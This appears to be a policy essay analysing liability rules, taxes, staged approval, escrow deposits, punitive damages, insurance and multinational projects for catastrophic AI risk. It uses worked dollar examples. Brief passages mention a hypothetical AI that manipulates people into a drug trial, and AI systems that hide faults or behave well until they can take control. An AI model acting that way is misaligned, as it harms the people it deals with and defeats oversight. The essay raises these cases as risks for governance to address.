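The next table assumes that the disaster costs the company nothing directly and that a court makes the company pay for all the harm, up to its $1 trillion. The risk again starts at 10 percent. The $125 billion is the estimated cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the $16 trillion is an estimate of what Covid-19 cost the United States. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, uses both figures to show how far the cost of a disaster could exceed what a company can pay.

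| Harm to others | Company pays | Company's choice | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $125 billion | $125 billion | $2 billion, 8% left | $2 billion, 8% left |
| $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $23 billion, 1% left | $23 billion, 1% left |
| $16 trillion | $1 trillion | $23 billion, 1% left | $51 billion, 0.06% left |
| $100 trillion | $1 trillion | $23 billion, 1% left | $69 billion, 0.01% left |

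Without liability, the company would spend nothing and leave the full 10 percent in every row. Liability therefore helps a great deal even with the largest disaster, but the company takes no more care to prevent it than to prevent one that would barely bankrupt it.

Shavell finds that the cap does less damage under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose the law requires the planner's level of care and the disaster would cost $2 trillion. The company can spend $30 billion on care and owe nothing, or spend $23 billion and face an expected payment of $10 billion, so obeying the law is cheaper. With a $100 trillion disaster, obeying costs $69 billion, so the company chooses to be negligent. In this model, it obeys for disasters of up to about $2.7 trillion, or e times its assets.

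Real courts are unlikely to demand that much care. The law professor Gabriel Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that American victims must prove that the developer neglected a well-established precaution that would have prevented their injury. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a court would probably not ask whether a company should have released its AI at all. Weil therefore prefers strict liability, which already makes people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were. But the company would then lose the option of escaping liability by taking care, and that option made the negligence rule effective in Shavell's model.

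Neither rule helps after extinction, because nobody is left to sue or pay. Weil points out that the courts might also stop working after a smaller catastrophe.

### Why a developer may ignore a tax

A developer with unlimited money could still ignore a tax that it never expected to pay. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a sole developer that sells a system to some or all of N households. Each additional user does some harm to every household, and the developer suffers χ times the harm to one household, where χ is 0 or 1. The developer therefore counts χ times the harm per household, while the planner counts N + χ times that harm. Since the developer charges users everything the system is worth to them, C is zero and nothing offsets the cost gap.

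A tax equal to the harm households actually suffer leads the developer to make the same decision as the planner if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk. But suppose they disagree about a release that would earn $50 billion and might do $1 trillion of damage. The regulator puts the chance of that damage at 10 percent, and the developer puts it at 1 percent. The regulator expects $100 billion of damage, but the developer expects a tax bill of only $10 billion, so it goes ahead with the release.

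The regulator could instead tax the developer based on the harm that the regulator itself expects. That would deal with the release decision, but the developer also decides how many people to test the system on. An optimistic developer tests on too many people because it expects a good result and a profitable release afterwards. To correct this, the tax would have to be higher for more optimistic developers, who would then pretend to be pessimistic.

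Guerreiro and colleagues propose approval in two stages. The regulator first either allows a full release or limits the developer to a test with a certain number of users. After the test, it allows the full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because every developer in the model wants at least as many users as the limit permits. The best limit is

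κ · (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α))

as long as this is no more than κ, the number of testers that makes an informative result certain. The chance of such a result with fewer testers, μ, is (μ/κ)^α. Λ compares the expected value of the information with the cost of exposing people to the system.

For example, let N be 300 million, κ 1 million and α 0.5. If the planner's Λ is 0.002, the regulator should allow 90,000 testers, which gives a 30 percent chance of an informative result. A developer that ignores most of the harm might have a Λ of 0.004 and would want 360,000 testers.

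Limited liability doesn't weaken this policy, because the policy requires developers to get permission rather than pay for harm. But the test is useful only if the regulator can stop the harm afterwards. If releasing a system is irreversible, the regulator can't test it first and has to allow or forbid it based on what it already believes. The regulator also has to count everyone's losses, because one that counts only its own citizens' losses would approve a system that harms people abroad.

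### Collecting the money before launch

Tan proposes that the developer put up capital before launching an AGI. The money would be held in escrow or back a catastrophe bond, out of the developer's reach. The developer would forfeit it by releasing the AGI without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. The penalty therefore doesn't depend on anyone surviving a catastrophe to collect it.

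For two racing states, Tan calculates that the capital must equal the whole global loss (2D in Tan's notation) to raise the launch threshold to the planner's. A sole developer already counts its own loss when it decides whether to launch, so by the same equations it has to post only the cost gap, D − L. If each of two states would lose $1 trillion, a sole developer would post $1 trillion instead of $2 trillion.

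These sums are larger than the proposal needs. In Tan's equations, the developer pays only if the AGI fails, but under the proposal it forfeits the capital after any uncertified release. If the chance of failure is 10 percent, a certain loss of $100 billion deters a developer as much as a 10 percent chance of losing $1 trillion. At that chance of failure, the capital needed for a $100 trillion disaster falls from $99 trillion to $9.9 trillion, which is still more than any company could raise.

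A smaller deposit can still change the decision. With the launch costs and risks used earlier, a sole developer launches any AGI worth more than $222 billion to it. If launching meant certainly forfeiting a $500 billion deposit, this threshold would rise to $778 billion, and the developer would not launch an AGI worth $500 billion. If it forfeited the deposit only after a failure, the threshold would be $278 billion, and it would launch that AGI.

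Tan concedes that nobody could post the full sum and expects the scheme to work best against severe but survivable failures. Tan argues that it should also reduce the risk of extinction, because the same misalignment could cause either kind of disaster and the developer cannot tell beforehand which it is risking. This argument is less convincing for a danger with a separate cause, such as a stranger using the system to design a virus. A developer could also decide that total strategic dominance was worth losing the money. A developer that obtains a certificate gets its money back, so the scheme's effectiveness then depends on how strict the certifier is.

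### Damages for near misses

Weil would make developers pay punitive damages after small accidents that could have been much worse. In one of Weil's examples, an AI system running a drug trial cannot find enough volunteers, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. Nobody intended this, and another system with the same fault might hide it until it could do far more damage. The developer would compensate the victims and also pay punitive damages for the catastrophe it had risked.

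Weil explains how to calculate them in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. If releasing the system created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the punitive damages from all the related lawsuits should add up to a millionth of the value of what extinction would destroy. With 8.2 billion lives at $1 million each, that is $8.2 billion. Each victim's share is

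N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

where N is now the expected harm that no court could compensate, here the $8.2 billion. CP is the victim's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total for all victims. EP measures how much the precautions that would have protected this victim would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe, and EA is the average of that measure over all victims. A victim who suffered $10 million of a total of $100 million in injuries would receive $820 million if EP was average, and $410 million if it was half the average.

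Without the last fraction in the formula, a developer might save money by preventing the small accidents and leaving the large risk alone. Weil acknowledges this danger in the discussion under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and wants the formula to give the fraction heavy weight. Juries would have to estimate both the fraction and the probability of a catastrophe that didn't happen, and Weil suggests that they rely on expert evidence from tests of the model's abilities and behaviour.

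Near misses would also have to be common. According to Weil, 1,000 of them for every catastrophe would let damages deter harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable harm, but 10 would probably be too few for the most extreme risks. If victims can collect at most $1 trillion at a time, deterring a $100 trillion disaster requires about 100 near misses, and deterring extinction, valued at $8,200 trillion, requires about 8,200. An AI system that behaved well until it could take control would produce no near misses.

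American law would also have to change. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they have no precedent for basing them on harm that never occurred. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make these changes. Legislatures could also announce the rule before the first accident, which courts cannot do.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil disagrees with van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulators take over. The disagreement matters most for dangers that give no warning. Weil accepts that if near misses turn out to be unlikely, society may need to require approval before AI systems are released, as it does for medicines.

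### Insurance and other people's money

Compulsory insurance would give an outside company a financial reason to check the developer's work. In Shavell's model, a developer that must insure against all the harm it could do pays a premium equal to the expected harm. If the insurer can observe the developer's precautions, each precaution lowers the premium, and the developer takes as much care as the planner would. The premium can be affordable even for an enormous disaster. If the risk is the planner's 0.01 percent, a fair premium for $100 trillion of cover is $10 billion.

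If the insurer cannot observe precautions, taking them doesn't lower the premium, and insurance can make the developer less careful. Shavell imagines a utility that has $200 million in assets and must buy a $1 billion policy. Without insurance, it might pay for better staff training to protect its own $200 million, but with the policy it has little reason to pay for training the insurer cannot see. An insurer that expected the AI company to take no care would charge $10 trillion for the $100 trillion policy, so the company could not afford to launch.

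No insurer could pay out $100 trillion either. Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI from their corporate policies. Any cover they do offer may be expensive. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that broad strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect by greatly raising the price of insurance against injury.

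A smaller policy could still help, because the developer would have to persuade an insurer less optimistic than itself. Weil proposes increasing the required cover with the system's dangerous capabilities. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) uses the example of nuclear power to argue that clear liability and mandatory insurance direct money towards modelling risks and designing safer systems, though they cannot replace regulation.

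Trout (2025) later applied the idea to the leading AI companies. One option is a law that focuses on catastrophic risks and encourages a specialised insurer or a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The law would forbid pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they insure. This design suits an industry with several firms, but if there is only one developer, the mutual has a single member and is therefore a captive.

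Friedman's proposal has the same difficulty, because a sole developer has no rivals to watch it or to pay for damage it can't cover. Under the proposal, if an AI company caused more damage than it could pay for, the other AI companies would cover the rest. Each company's share would depend on its riskiness, judged by factors such as its computing power and AI revenue. The companies would then have a reason to watch each other and share safety techniques. To stop a company from relying on its rivals' money, Friedman would usually make it use up its own first.

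Shavell suggests extending liability to other parties that have some control over the one that causes the harm, such as a parent company. For a sole AI developer, these might be its large shareholders, its chip supplier and the owner of its data centres. If they had $9 trillion between them and could dictate the developer's safety budget, the amount at stake would rise to $10 trillion. They would want the developer to spend $46 billion on safety, which would reduce the risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. Investors without that control would pay for disasters they could not prevent, and might refuse to invest.

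Shavell also considers criminal penalties, because people who have little money to lose may still fear prison. Directors of an AI company could face prison for releasing a system without permission. Like Tan's deposit, that penalty would work only if it applied before the catastrophe.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive has been in force since December 2024, but it applies only to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Until then, the 1985 directive applies. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) adds that products already on sale stay under the 1985 directive unless a later update changes them substantially.

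The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and AI. According to Inside Privacy, manufacturers are liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and victims can claim for psychological harm. The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their case. Each EU country has to write it into national law, and in June Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* found many behind schedule.

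Guerreiro and colleagues describe the United States as relying mostly on existing tort law, consumer protection and industry-specific rules. They see the European Union's AI Act, with its bans and its supervised trials of new systems, as closer to their two-stage approval. The European directive makes it easier to win a claim, but a company still could not pay a $100 trillion debt.

### Adding members to a state's project

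No higher court can make a state pay, and its own courts may not be able to either, because sovereign immunity generally protects governments from lawsuits. Weil notes that even if a government gives up this immunity, its officials care more about political consequences than financial ones. States sometimes pay voluntarily. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million, about half of what Canada had asked for. A state that had just gained control of advanced AI could refuse to pay a much larger claim.

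Another way to narrow a state's cost gap is to bring the people who would suffer the harm into the project. Suppose that a disaster harms everyone in the world equally and that a joint project counts all its members' losses. If the members have a share s of the world's people, L is sD, so

D/L = 1/s.

A country with 4 percent of the world's people has a ratio of 25. If it brings in partners that raise the share to 21 percent, roughly that of the United States and China together, the ratio falls to about 5. At 60 percent, it is about 1.7. The next table applies these shares to a $100 trillion disaster in the exponential spending model.

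| Members' share of the world's people | D/L | Safety spending | Risk that remains | Spending plus the world's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 25 | $37 billion | 0.25% | $287 billion |
| 21% | 4.8 | $53 billion | 0.05% | $101 billion |
| 60% | 1.7 | $64 billion | 0.02% | $81 billion |
| 100% | 1 | $69 billion | 0.01% | $79 billion |

The first expansion adds 17 percentage points to the share of global losses that the project counts and saves the world $186 billion. The second adds 39 points but saves only $20 billion, and bringing in everyone else saves less than $2 billion. Early members make more difference because they increase the counted losses by a larger proportion. Raising the share from 4 to 5 percent lowers the ratio of global losses to counted losses from 25 to 20, but raising it from 60 to 61 percent lowers the ratio only from 1.67 to 1.64.

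With the exponential formula, the cost of leaving people out is

(1/k)(D/L − 1 − ln(D/L)),

which doesn't depend on the size of the disaster. With the slower formula, p0/(1 + kx), the three expansions save about $810 billion, $180 billion and $21 billion. The first is still by far the most valuable.

These figures count every life equally. As calculated earlier, a project of all 43 advanced economies has a ratio of 7 by lives but 2.5 by income, because its members are rich. A joint project of the United States and China has a ratio of about 5 by lives and 3 by income. A planner would therefore prefer the two-country project when counting lives and the larger group when counting income.

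### Who decides, and who pays

The calculation assumes that delegates count their citizens' losses in full. If they give those losses a weight of g, the ratio is 1/(gs). A project with 60 percent of the world's people whose delegates count only 30 percent of their losses has a ratio of 5.6, which is worse than the 4.8 of a project with 21 percent whose delegates count them in full. Adding a government that ignores its own people's losses therefore does little to lower the ratio.

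The voting rules matter just as much. Forethought has suggested Intelsat, a satellite organisation that the United States and its partners founded in 1964, as a model for an international AGI project. Intelsat's members invested money and received profits and votes according to their shares. Under a later agreement, they also had to cover legal claims that exceeded the organisation's insurance. But the American member began with 61 percent of the votes. An AI project could similarly include countries with 60 percent of the world's people and still give one country, with 4 percent, enough votes to decide by simple majority. If that country voted only in its own interest, the ratio of the global cost to its own cost would still be 25.

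The *Multinational AGI Consortium*, which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023, would be the only organisation in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Its member states would jointly support and control it, and share the benefits fairly. The design does not rely on compensation for losses, but this is a smaller weakness than it seems, because compensation would be worthless after extinction, while members with real control could stop a launch beforehand.

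A windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020 and Tan recommends, shares only profits. The developer promises in advance to give away part of any very large profit. If a sole developer gave away half of an AGI's value, its launch threshold in Tan's model would double from $222 billion to $444 billion. But a catastrophe would then destroy less of its own future profit, so it would have less reason to spend on safety. In the bargain that Stafford and Trager describe, a leader shares older discoveries with a rival that stops its research. Like a windfall clause, this bargain leaves the leader in control.

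New countries that join the project bring their share of the benefits as well as the harm. If both are spread evenly across the world, the original country would already choose the right launch date, and adding members improves only the spending on safety. If the original country would keep most of the gains, adding members that would suffer from a disaster but gain little from success makes the project more cautious. Members that urgently want cheap medicine or faster growth may make it less cautious.

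Negotiation also has drawbacks. In the example, bringing in the last 40 percent of the world is worthwhile only if it costs less than $2 billion. Talks that last for years could give another developer time to catch up, and each new member increases the number of people who could steal the system. These are reasons to start with a few populous countries and admit others later, but the founders may then resist giving up votes, especially once the system looks valuable.

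People who will be born after the launch have no delegates, even in a project that includes every country. If their losses are given Jones's weight, a project with 60 percent of the world's people would leave five times as much risk as the long-term planner would. The founding treaty could set a stricter limit on behalf of future people, but the living members could later vote to relax it.
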